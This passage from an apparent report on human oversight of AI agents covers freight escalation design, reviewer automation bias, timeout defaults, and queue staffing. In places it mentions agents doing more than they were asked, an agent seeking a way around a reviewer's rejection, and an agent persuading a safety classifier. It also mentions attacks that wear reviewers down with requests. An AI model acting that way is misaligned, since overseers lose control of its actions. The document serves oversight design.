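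Experienced users seem less likely to approve each step. In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they stepped in more when something seemed unusual. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening, but people who distrusted the agent may also have quit long before their 750th session. Either way, a clerk can't listen to 100 phone calls at once the way a programmer can watch one agent on a screen.

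*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes programmers who still review a few kinds of action themselves. Two check anything the agent sends to other people, and a third checks each change to live systems by hand. The broker's gates for higher prices and messages to customers follow much the same pattern.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

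Even with fewer requests, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two resulting errors, overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and following its advice when it is wrong. In freight, a reviewer might not notice that the agent asked about the wrong shipment, or might approve a second truck for freight that has already left.

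Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, although they had been warned in the instructions that the checks covered only the basics. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, they readily saw that something was wrong. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but they suggest that a visible failure keeps reviewers alert only briefly.

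Showing people more of the agent's work, an obvious remedy, has had disappointing results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, using an agent that looks things up on the web. The standard display listed every step the agent had taken, with screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the answer. When the second study condensed the steps into a flowchart, participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers, and several explained that the process had looked reasonable. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the figure was 65%, although the two displays were tested on different tasks.

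In the third study, a refined version of that list helped people find errors faster but barely changed overall accuracy, which was 77% compared with 73% for the standard display. People who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the standard display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the cause was the green check marks, which appeared beside every requirement the agent had classified as met, including those it had not met.

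Most of this evidence comes from programming and web searches. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so the percentages may not apply in a dispatch office.

### The handover message

When the agent escalates a case, the software sends the reviewer a message, and the reviewer often knows nothing else about the shipment. Suppose a carrier was due to collect six pallets on Monday and took four. A poor message might read:

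> Load 48213: pickup exception. The carrier had a capacity issue, and part of the shipment is still outstanding. I recommend rebooking for $95 to protect the delivery date. Confidence: 96%. Approve or reject?

The recommendation may well be right, but the reviewer can't tell how many pallets are missing, who reported them missing, or whether a cheaper truck is available tomorrow. Rejecting the request leaves the pallets where they are. Approving it takes one click, while checking it means opening the TMS and finding the call recording.

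A good message for the same shipment has six fields.

| Field | Message |
|---|---|
| What happened | The carrier took four of six pallets on Monday. Two are probably still on the shipper's dock in Joliet. |
| What the agent tried | Called the carrier at 9:12 and reached the dispatcher. Called the shipper at 9:20 and 9:35; no answer. |
| Evidence and source | Order for six pallets (TMS). "He took four, the trailer was full" (dispatcher, recording at 0:48). Terminal scan of four pallets, Monday 7:40 p.m. (carrier's tracking message). **Not confirmed:** that the other two are on the dock and ready. |
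| Decision needed | When should the last two pallets travel? |
| Options and costs | A: Truck today, $95 extra; all six arrive Thursday as promised. B: Truck tomorrow at the agreed rate; two pallets arrive Friday. C: Hold the four at the terminal, $60 storage; all six arrive Friday. D: Ask for more information, give another instruction or take over the case. |
| Deadline | 11:00 today, the carrier's cut-off for option A. If nobody answers, the software books B, which staff can cancel free until 6:00 tomorrow. |

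The first field describes the situation in the world rather than giving the software's name for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a technical command without its effect, so the user couldn't make an informed choice. A freight reviewer who sees "execute rebook, load 48213" likewise can't tell what approving it would do.

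The list of what the agent tried keeps the reviewer from repeating those steps. Here it also shows that nobody has spoken to the shipper. A reviewer who knows the warehouse manager's mobile number might settle the case with one call.

Each piece of evidence needs a source that the reviewer can open quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A link to second 48 of a four-minute recording meets that condition, but a link to the whole recording may not. Wherever possible, ordinary software should copy facts straight from the TMS and the carrier's messages, so that the agent's mistakes don't appear as evidence.

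The agent's own argument is best left out of this field. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It found that the classifier did worse when it saw both those explanations and the agent's tool results. A fluent justification may persuade people just as easily. The line for unconfirmed facts also matters because reviewers can miss an agent's guesses. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent often couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed.

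The options should let the reviewer do more than approve or reject a proposal. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for this because rejecting a proposal didn't let them say what they wanted done. Each option should show its cost, the delay it would cause, and whether staff can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, also suggests showing whether an action can be undone.

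### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

The good message contains no recommendation, although the agent presumably has one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the problem as anchoring, meaning that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations made people more inclined to say yes but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts were better at the task than novices, but the recommendations shifted their decisions just as much.

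This matters most for escalated cases, because the agent is bad at those. If reviewers always accepted its recommendation on the 100 unusual cases, all 30 mistakes would remain, and the $400 spent on reviews would bring the broker's daily cost to $2,800, which is more than with no escalation.

One remedy is to show reviewers the recommendation only after they have made their own choice. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can go on. *AI Watchdog* concludes from earlier research that, in one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps all failed.

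Choosing first costs little enough to try anyway. If it adds 30 seconds to each of the 100 unusual cases, it costs the broker $25 a day, so preventing one $40 mistake would more than cover that day's cost. If the agent's choice differs, the reviewer can look at the evidence again. The software should record the reviewer's first and final choices so that people can tell whether the second look helps.

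An approval request shows the reviewer what the agent proposes to do. The software could also ask a question about the proposal, such as whether anyone has confirmed that the freight is ready. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions on 214 people reviewing an AI system's plans for writing tasks. People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered "what if" questions. But they did not do significantly better than people who got no questions, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks found their judgements less accurate. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. A broker that adds such a question should compare results with and without it rather than rely on whether reviewers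 like it.

### Single actions or a plan

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may, since plans are rarer and show more about where the work is going. But a programmer can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another method, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

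An older experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), is less encouraging. It had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the assistant's plans were sound and three had flaws. On a 0-to-1 measure of well-placed trust, participants scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on the sound plans but only between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed ones, because many also trusted the flawed plans. Letting people edit the plans made the sound ones slightly worse and improved only one of the flawed ones. The assistant's model is now well out of date, but participants struggled with plans that looked plausible, and newer models write those more fluently.

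In the four-pallet case, Option A means booking a truck, keeping Thursday's dock appointment and telling the customer that the freight will come in two parts. Approving these together is quicker than approving them separately and makes conflicts easier to see. A reviewer who approved the truck at 9:50 and the message at 10:20 might not notice that the two no longer matched.

That approval should cover only the listed actions, for this shipment and at these prices. If the carrier now wants $120, the case goes back to the reviewer. The limit on actions matters too, because practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

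For longer jobs, a single approval at the start isn't enough, and a single check at the end comes late. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for placing checks in between. It compares the time a person needs to confirm the work so far with the expected time to find an error later, correct it and redo everything after it. More checks are needed when steps are unreliable or repairs are slow. In a five-step example where the agent gets the first two steps right only 70% of the time, the model places checks after the second and third steps, and the agent then finishes the job. In a trial with 48 people, 81% preferred such checks to a single one at the end, and participants completed tasks 13.5% faster with them.

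The model accounts only for time. It assumes that anyone who looks at an error will recognise it and that the agent can redo a wrong step, which a freight agent often can't do once a carrier has accepted a booking. On a damage claim that runs for a month, the broker could use the model to decide when to check the paperwork, and require separate approval before any settlement offer.

### When nobody answers

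The carrier's cut-off is 11:00. A review takes eight minutes, and the agent needs perhaps five more to call the carrier and book, so someone has to open the case by 10:47. The software might offer it to a second reviewer at 10:15 and to the shift supervisor at 10:35, but no such schedule will work if the queue is long.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the software applies a safe default. This should be an action that the agent may already take alone, that staff can undo, and that does little harm if it is wrong. In Claude Code, the agent stops and asks the user after the classifier has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session, and if there is no user to ask, the software ends the run. Stopping is usually safe when the work is code, but freight left on a dock gets later by the hour, so the right default depends on the decision.

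| Decision waiting | Default after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Collect two pallets left behind | Book tomorrow's truck at the agreed rate |
| Pay more than the agreed rate | Refuse the price and keep the agreed-rate booking |
| Use a carrier that is not on the approved list | Don't book |
| Release freight to a driver whose details don't match | Keep the freight and pay for the driver's waiting time |
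| Promise a customer a new delivery date | Send nothing; the next shift calls the customer first |

Silence should never count as approval for something the agent isn't allowed to do alone. If it did, the broker's limits would stop applying whenever the office was too busy to respond, and a thief could get a request approved by sending it late on a Friday. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for an explicit, recorded decision before the agent resumes. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests.

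When a review times out, carrying out the agent's proposal would be a poor default, even for permitted actions. If 20 of the 100 unusual cases timed out and their proposals went ahead, about six would go wrong, at a cost of $240. Reviewing all 20 would cost $80. The log should also record these cases as timed out, because an auditor who finds "approved" beside a booking will assume that somebody looked at it.

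### Who owns the case afterwards

After a reviewer chooses an option, the carrier may still refuse the booking, or the driver may find the dock closed. Each case therefore needs one named owner until there is evidence that the freight is moving, such as a terminal scan.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of human decision offered by Amazon's software for building agents. With user confirmation, a person approves the proposed action and the agent carries it out. With return of control, the agent hands the task back so that the person can change details or add information before anything happens.

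After a confirmation, the agent can do the remaining work and watch for the scan, while the reviewer stays responsible for the case. If something fails, the case should go back to the same reviewer, who already knows about the four pallets. A new reviewer would need another eight minutes to learn the same facts.

If the reviewer takes over completely, the software should lock the shipment so that the agent can't call the carrier or change the booking. Otherwise the reviewer may be negotiating a truck for this afternoon while the agent books one for tomorrow. The agent may also look for a way around a rejection, so a reviewer who rejects the $95 truck should have to choose what happens next.

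Open cases still need an owner when a reviewer's shift ends. At 6 p.m., the software can list each reviewer's open cases and ask for the name of the person taking over, who then confirms. Until then, the shift supervisor is responsible for them. The customer should also know whom to call, since the agent can't explain the reviewer's decisions, such as why they chose Friday over Thursday.

### Signs that review has stopped working

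Speed is the clearest sign that a reviewer has not checked the evidence. A reviewer who settles a partial pickup in four seconds has not listened to the dispatcher. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time probably went on repairing the code. A fast decision is weaker evidence in an easy case, so it is best to compare decisions of the same kind. The software can also record whether the reviewer opened any of the evidence.

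Counting clicks and keystrokes would be misleading. In the same experiment, programmers who caught defects spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed them. Asking reviewers how confident they feel doesn't help much either, since the programmers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 for caught defects and 3.5 for missed ones.

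An approval rate can be interpreted only alongside the agent's accuracy. Perfect reviewers would approve 70 of the agent's proposals for the 100 unusual cases and reject the 30 mistakes. If reviewers approve 95, they have missed at least 25 of those mistakes. Across all 1,000 cases, perfect reviewers would approve 94%, while reviewers who catch only 13.6% of the mistakes would approve about 99%. That gap is easy to overlook on a dashboard, so the broker should calculate the expected rate in advance. It should also compare approval rates in the first and last hours of a shift, because the testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell so far within a session.

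Reviewers may also find ways to stop the requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. In a freight office, a reviewer might similarly select forty cases and approve them together, or a supervisor might raise a price limit to clear the pending requests.

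The broker shouldn't raise the agent's authority limit just because reviewers have approved a long run of its actions. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests, and sometimes skipping the review altogether, because they were tired or short of time. The broker also needs to know how many of the approved actions were right. It can find out how many mistakes its reviewers catch by planting test cases with known answers.

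## Staffing the people who take escalations

A reviewer who catches every planted mistake still can't help a shipment that sits in the queue until after the carrier's cut-off. The broker has to work out how many reviewers it needs, and the total hours of work are a poor guide. It still has to do this after automating. Dan Bailey, chief executive of the automation company Nexcade, told Johnson (2026) that freight forwarders handle twice as many files per person in the workflows his company targets, but that exceptions are still a main source of time and cost over a whole shipment. Bailey sells the automation, so he has little reason to exaggerate the work it leaves behind.

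### How long a case waits

The 100 unusual cases average 10 an hour over a ten-hour day. At 8 minutes each, they take 80 minutes of work an hour, so two reviewers, who have 120 minutes between them, are busy 67% of the time. Some cases still have to wait because they arrive unevenly. Three may arrive within five minutes and then none for the next twenty.

Call centres estimate this wait with the Erlang C formula, which goes back to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges. Let c be the number of reviewers, s the average length of a review, and a the workload, meaning the average number of reviewers the cases keep busy. Here a is 80/60, or 1.33. The probability that a new case has to wait is:

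**C = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a)**

The average wait, counting the cases that don't wait at all, is:

**W = C × s/(c − a)**

With two reviewers, B is 0.89 × 3, or 2.67, and the other terms add up to 2.33. So C is 2.67/5, or 53%, and the average wait is about 6 minutes. Around 4% of cases wait more than half an hour.

| Escalations per hour | Reviewers | Time busy | Cases that wait | Average wait |
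|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 53% | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 2 | 80% | 71% | 14 minutes |
| 14 | 2 | 93% | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 14 | 3 | 62% | 38% | 3 minutes |

A 40% rise in cases makes the wait more than eight times as long, and adding a third reviewer cuts it to 3 minutes. The 54-minute wait is a long-run average that a queue takes days to reach. If the queue starts empty every morning, the average wait over one shift would be lower, with the longest waits late in the afternoon, when the cut-offs fall.

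All of this depends on the reviewers sharing one queue. If each had their own customers and received 5 cases an hour, the average wait would be 16 minutes instead of 6, because one reviewer could be idle while the other had four cases waiting.

Longer reviews have the same effect as more cases, and escalated work may well take longer than the broker's old records suggest. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests. Of the 11,069 chats the agent handled, 65% ended up with the worker. When monitoring software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent, the chat lasted 19% longer than a comparable one handled by a person from the start. If the customer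 was already frustrated, it lasted 41% longer. These times include the agent's part of the chat, so they don't show how much longer the worker spent. But if the broker's reviews took 19% longer than planned, the average wait would rise from 6 minutes to 16.

Reviewers' idle time also costs money. The $4 for a review covers 8 minutes of work, which is $30 an hour. Two reviewers cost $600 for a ten-hour day but do only $400 worth of reviews. If nobody uses the rest of their time, each review costs $6, and the escalation threshold drops from 90% to 85%. With three reviewers, each review costs $9 and the threshold is about 78%. Unusual cases should go to people whether there are two reviewers or three. The broker can recover some of the money by giving reviewers work they can drop at any moment, such as checking the morning's sample of pickup records.

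*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, also applies the Erlang formula to escalations. It argues that a company can't set an escalation rule separately from the staffing behind it, because the rule determines how many cases arrive. A broker should therefore rerun the formula before adding a trigger for five important customers.

### When escalations arrive together

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but in freight they often share a cause. A snowstorm may stop trucks across three states, a port may close, or a carrier's dispatch system may fail, leaving its dispatchers unable to look anything up.

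Suppose the 100 escalations arrive in groups of four, at random times. The reviewers are still busy 67% of the time, but the average wait is 23 minutes. With groups of ten, the average wait is 58 minutes. A manager who looks only at how busy the reviewers are could not tell these days from a calm one.

A single large burst is worse. If a storm adds 40 cases at 2 p.m., two reviewers need 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear them, even if they do nothing else. But another 10 cases arrive every hour and the pair can finish only 15, so the backlog shrinks by 5 an hour and lasts eight hours, well past the end of the shift. With a third reviewer, it would clear in a little over three hours.

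It makes sense to plan staffing for ordinary days with the Erlang formula, then test the plan on bad ones. The broker can take the arrival times from the ten worst days in its log, run them through a simple simulation with two, three and four reviewers, and count the missed cut-offs. It may find that two reviewers and a clerk on call for a few hours do better than three reviewers every day.

### Gatekeepers

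Operations researchers have studied a similar arrangement for decades. In a gatekeeper system, a first worker, such as a family doctor, either solves a problem or refers it to a more expensive specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who is less likely to solve more complex problems, and derives the best referral rate for the firm. The gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is, but the firm doesn't. The paper shows that bonuses based on the referral rate alone don't always produce the best result, and that the firm may also have to reward the number of customers served.

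In 2018, managers at a mid-sized US bank wanted call-centre staff to transfer fewer calls about access to online banking. Staff were transferring anywhere from 4% to 37% of these calls. The managers began scoring each call out of 100 and took off 20 points for a transfer. Hathaway (2022) reports that the median transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9% within six months, but this doesn't show whether staff solved the calls they kept.

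Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, tested transfer penalties on 273 people recruited online. Participants had limited time to solve requests. The first attempt at a request worked half the time, and the second always worked but took longer. After a failed first attempt, they could try again for 100 points or transfer the request and start on the next. Some participants lost 10 points for every transfer. They were right to transfer less, but their transfer rate fell about 14 percentage points more than the penalty justified. This overreaction nearly disappeared when transferring was clearly the better choice. In a second experiment, with 121 people, participants transferred more when another request was waiting, and on average they adjusted by about the right amount.

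People thus seem to handle a queue better than a penalty. An AI agent earns no bonus, but its vendor and the staff who set its threshold may. If their pay depends on the automation rate, every escalation counts against them, which gives them a reason to set the threshold too low. Shumsky and Pinker's result suggests also tying pay to a second measure, which in freight could be the share of checked cases the agent got right.

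Other parts of the theory change when the first server is a machine. A human gatekeeper should transfer a request sooner when other customers are waiting. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, simulated a service desk with room for six waiting customers and found that transferring once three were waiting earned almost as much as the best possible policy. In their model, a chatbot makes every attempt it has before transferring a customer, because it can serve any number of customers at once and its time costs almost nothing. They also found that a company that adds a chatbot may do best to keep the same number of staff and let them spend longer on each request.

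A shipment can be delayed while an agent keeps working on a problem before escalating it. On Taobao, escalations prompted by customer frustration tended to come late in the chat. Workers who took over then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Customers' ratings were 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, and the share who came back with the same problem was 6 percentage points higher. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, ratings fell by only 0.5 points, though workers chose these chats and may have picked ones that were easier to rescue. A similar pattern is plausible in freight when an agent has already called a dispatcher three times before a worker takes over.

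The agent therefore needs a time limit as well as a limit on attempts. For the four pallets, a reviewer had to open the message by 10:47 to make the 11:00 cut-off. Since about 4% of cases wait more than half an hour, the agent should stop trying and escalate by 10:17.

Reviewers are gatekeepers too, because they can pass cases up to a supervisor or a policy owner. *Gatekeepers at Work*, a study of a maternity hospital, found that busy midwives gave fewer epidurals to women with straightforward births and referred more of the complex cases to doctors. A busy freight reviewer might likewise skip the call to the warehouse and refer more of the hard shipments to a supervisor, whose queue would then grow on the same day as everyone else's.

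Replacing a human gatekeeper with software also loses the cues that people notice but that never reach the data. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, models this tradeoff. Human gatekeepers can act on those cues, but they can also refer cases to suit themselves. Software does neither, so in the model it is the better choice when self-serving referrals do more harm than the cues do good. A clerk who has spoken to the same dispatcher for years may recognize that "it should be on the truck" means nobody has looked. If routine calls depend on such knowledge, the broker should expect the agent to miss some cases that the clerk would have escalated.

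### Robots that need help

Warehouses face the same staffing problem with robots that pick items or put them on shelves. When a robot can't find a grip or a box jams, someone has to help, either on the spot or through a camera and a remote connection. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep running. If a robot runs unaided for a time U and each intervention takes a time H, including the time to understand what went wrong, then:

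**fan-out = U/H + 1**

A robot that runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help gives a fan-out of 11. Halving the time per intervention raises fan-out as much as doubling the time between interventions, so showing the operator the problem clearly can help as much as improving the robot.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the robots stop one after another, but real robots stop at random and sometimes wait for help. If the stops and repair times vary as they do in Erlang's formula, each of the 11 robots runs 76% of the time, compared with 91% if help always came immediately. With six robots per person, each runs 86% of the time. The right number of robots per person depends on whether an idle robot or an idle person costs more.

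Amazon's paper *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a robot that stows items in fabric shelves. People checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
| Robot keeps the item and gives up | 9.3% | Another attempt later |
| Item falls to the floor | 3.8% | A person has to deal with it |
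| Other fault, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | Someone should put it right |
| Damage | 0.2% | A person has to deal with it |

The robot failed in 14% of attempts, but only 4.8% left work for people. Hudson and colleagues say that retries and dropped items often have similar causes, such as too little space in the bin. The robot retries if its sensors detect the problem before it lets go of the item, and otherwise the item drops. A drop is therefore the physical equivalent of a silent error, and better detection would turn some drops into retries, which only take extra time.

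In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. At that pace and these failure rates, one robot would leave about 13 defects an hour. If each defect took a minute to fix, five robots would keep one person fully occupied. That person would have to be in the building, because a remote operator watching by camera can't pick up fallen items.

The 85.9% success rate also covers only items that someone had already screened. Amazon designed the system for 80% of the items in the warehouse. A worker checks each item for damage, keeps out unsuitable ones such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. Anyone comparing robots by their published success rates should also count that worker, the people who stow the remaining items, and the people who clear up defects.

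### When the queue overflows

If 40 cases are waiting at 2 p.m. and all have a 4 p.m. cut-off, two reviewers can decide at most 30 of them. The other ten will get the safe default for their kind of decision. Taking cases in order of arrival leaves it to chance which ten those are. Reviewers do better to rank the cases by how much harm the default would do if it were wrong, and leave the ten lowest-ranked cases to the default. For example, holding a pallet of printer paper until tomorrow does less harm than holding a part for a stopped production line. When the cut-offs differ and the reviewers can meet them all, they should take the earliest first. A case whose cut-off has passed should leave the queue at once, because reviewing it delays cases that can still be decided in time.

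One decision may settle many of the 40. If 25 of them are stuck because the same terminal has closed, a supervisor can decide to hold them where they are until it reopens, and the software can apply this to every shipment bound for that terminal. It should exclude any with perishable goods or a fixed delivery date. This differs from approving 25 requests in bulk because someone has checked the fact they all depend on.

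The broker can also slow the agent down. At 100 calls an hour, the agent normally produces 10 escalations. Slowing every call would delay the 90 that need no person, so it is better to hold back only the calls likely to escalate, such as those to carriers in the storm area. Shipments that the agent hasn't called about still have cut-offs, so they need ranking too.

If the agent itself fails, there are 1,000 cases to review, and two reviewers can handle only 150 in a ten-hour day. The broker should decide in advance which shipments come first and which staff it can borrow from other desks. *SARC* requires the software to refuse any action that no operator can review in time, but this rule is too strict for an ordinary rebooking.

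The most tempting remedy is to lower the escalation threshold so that the agent keeps more cases, and research on limited reviewer capacity supports this in principle. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) weighs the harm of relying on an AI's judgement of a post in content moderation against the congestion that one more review would cause. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats how much to automate and how to allocate staff across several queues as one decision. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold is 1 − M/w, where w is the cost of a mistake and M is the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes to other cases.

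In the example, M can be far more than $4. At 10 escalations an hour, one extra case adds about half an hour of waiting in total, most of it to other cases. At 14 an hour, it adds about 15 hours in the long run. If an hour of waiting costs the broker $5, M is about $6.50 on a normal day, and the threshold should be 84%. At 14 an hour, M is about $78, nearly twice the cost of the mistake the review might prevent. The broker then has to cut escalations or pay $30 an hour for a third reviewer, and the reviewer is clearly cheaper.

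Lowering the threshold on the day is riskier than the mathematics suggests, because Saketos and colleagues assume that the agent's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same over time. A storm breaks that assumption. Dispatchers give answers that the agent has rarely heard, so 90% confidence may no longer correspond to the same accuracy as it did last week. Reviewers also see fewer cases, so people are slower to notice that accuracy has dropped.

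A small change to the threshold can also have no effect, while a slightly larger one has a big effect. Any threshold between 70% and 92% sends the same 100 cases to people. A manager who lowers it to 80% sees no drop in cases and lowers it again. Below 70%, the queue empties at once, and the agent makes about 30 mistakes a day that cost $1,200. Many of these mistakes lead to complaints and wasted trips the next morning, while the same staff are still clearing the backlog. By then the manager may have forgotten to restore the old setting.

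If the broker wants an overload setting, it should write one on a calm day. The setting could let the agent decide a few named kinds of case without escalating them, as long as staff can still reverse those decisions the next morning. It could also require someone to check all of the decisions that morning, and it could expire at the end of the shift.

### Keeping reviewers in practice

An agent that works well leaves reviewers with mostly hard cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who then gets less practice but has to take over when something unusual happens, which calls for more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant rely on what they learned while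 running it by hand, and that later operators won't have that experience. Today's freight reviewers have probably made thousands of pickup calls, but someone who joins in two years may never have made one.

Evidence from aviation supports part of this. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. A reviewer's work is almost entirely mental work of this kind.

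*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Nobody seems to have run a similar study in a dispatch office.

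The Taobao experiment offers some support for mixed jobs. Workers who supervised the agent also kept handling other chats alone. In those chats, their ratings rose by 0.09 points and they switched away to other customers less often. Wang and colleagues argue that full-time supervisors might notice trouble sooner but would lose touch with customers' problems and spend all day with frustrated people. The argument is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because it lasted only 17 days and had no full-time supervisors.

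Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. The equivalent in freight is inexpensive. Suppose each of the two reviewers makes five routine pickup calls a day when the queue is empty. At 8 minutes each, the ten calls take 80 of the reviewers' combined 400 free minutes. If they get 5% of the calls wrong and the agent would have got 2% wrong, the extra mistakes cost about $12 a day. New staff could spend their first few weeks on such calls before taking any escalations.

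Rotating reviewers between desks maintains a broader range of skills. A reviewer who spends one week in four booking trucks will know which carriers answer the phone after five and which warehouses close for lunch. The broker needs enough other trained people to cover the queue that week, and it can also call on them when a storm arrives.

Routine calls don't prepare reviewers for a port closure, so the broker can run an exercise that replays the cases from last year's worst day. With the agent switched off, reviewers decide which shipments to save first.

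## What overrides do to error rates

Operators sometimes disagree with the agent about shipments it never escalated. A clerk might cancel a rebooking that looks wrong. Replacing the system's decision like this is called an override. Companies usually allow overrides because they believe the person stepping in knows something the system doesn't. Several firms have tested this belief in large field experiments, and it held for some kinds of decisions but not others.

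### When an override pays

Overrides help only if, in the cases people choose to overrule, they are right more often than the system, and by enough to repay their time. Let p be the system's accuracy in the overruled cases, q the operators' accuracy in those same cases, t the cost of an operator's time per override and w the cost of a wrong action. Overrides save money on average when:

**q − p > t/w**

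In the example, an override takes $4 of operator time and a mistake costs $40, so overrides save money only if the operators' accuracy on the overruled cases exceeds the agent's by more than 10 percentage points. If each shipment has only one right action, the agent and the operator can't both be right when they disagree, so overrides can save money only if the agent is right in fewer than 45% of those cases.

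That standard is hard to meet when the agent is usually right. If the 100 unusual cases go to reviewers, the agent handles the other 900 alone and gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 3.3%. Operators have to pick out a group of these 900 cases in which the agent is wrong more than 55% of the time. Suppose they overrule 50 actions, correcting 20 mistakes but reversing 30 actions that were right. This fixes two-thirds of the agent's mistakes but raises the number of wrong actions from 30 to 40, and the broker loses $600 a day, including the cost of the operators' time. If they correct the same 20 mistakes and reverse only five right actions, the number of wrong actions falls to 15 and the broker saves $500 a day.

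The formula doesn't include the operators' accuracy across all cases. A clerk who would get only 90% of the 900 cases right can still improve the results by overriding the agent only when a shipper has just phoned with news. But checking all 900 actions for mistakes, at 30 seconds each, takes seven and a half hours and costs $225, so the overrides would have to prevent about six mistakes a day to cover that cost.

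### Experiments that switched overrides off

A company can measure the value of overrides by letting people make them and then ignoring a random share. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a US car parts chain. The chain's software used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to flag slow-selling parts for removal from each store's shelves. The chain's buyers rejected more than half of these choices and kept the parts. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while other, randomly selected stores followed the software. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

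For new products, though, they raised it by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, but the buyers talked to manufacturers all the time. Car dealerships handle replacement parts during the warranty period and get them from the manufacturers, so a manufacturer knows how a part is selling before an independent retailer does. The overall result was negative because most of the chain's parts were mature or in decline, and the software did better on those.

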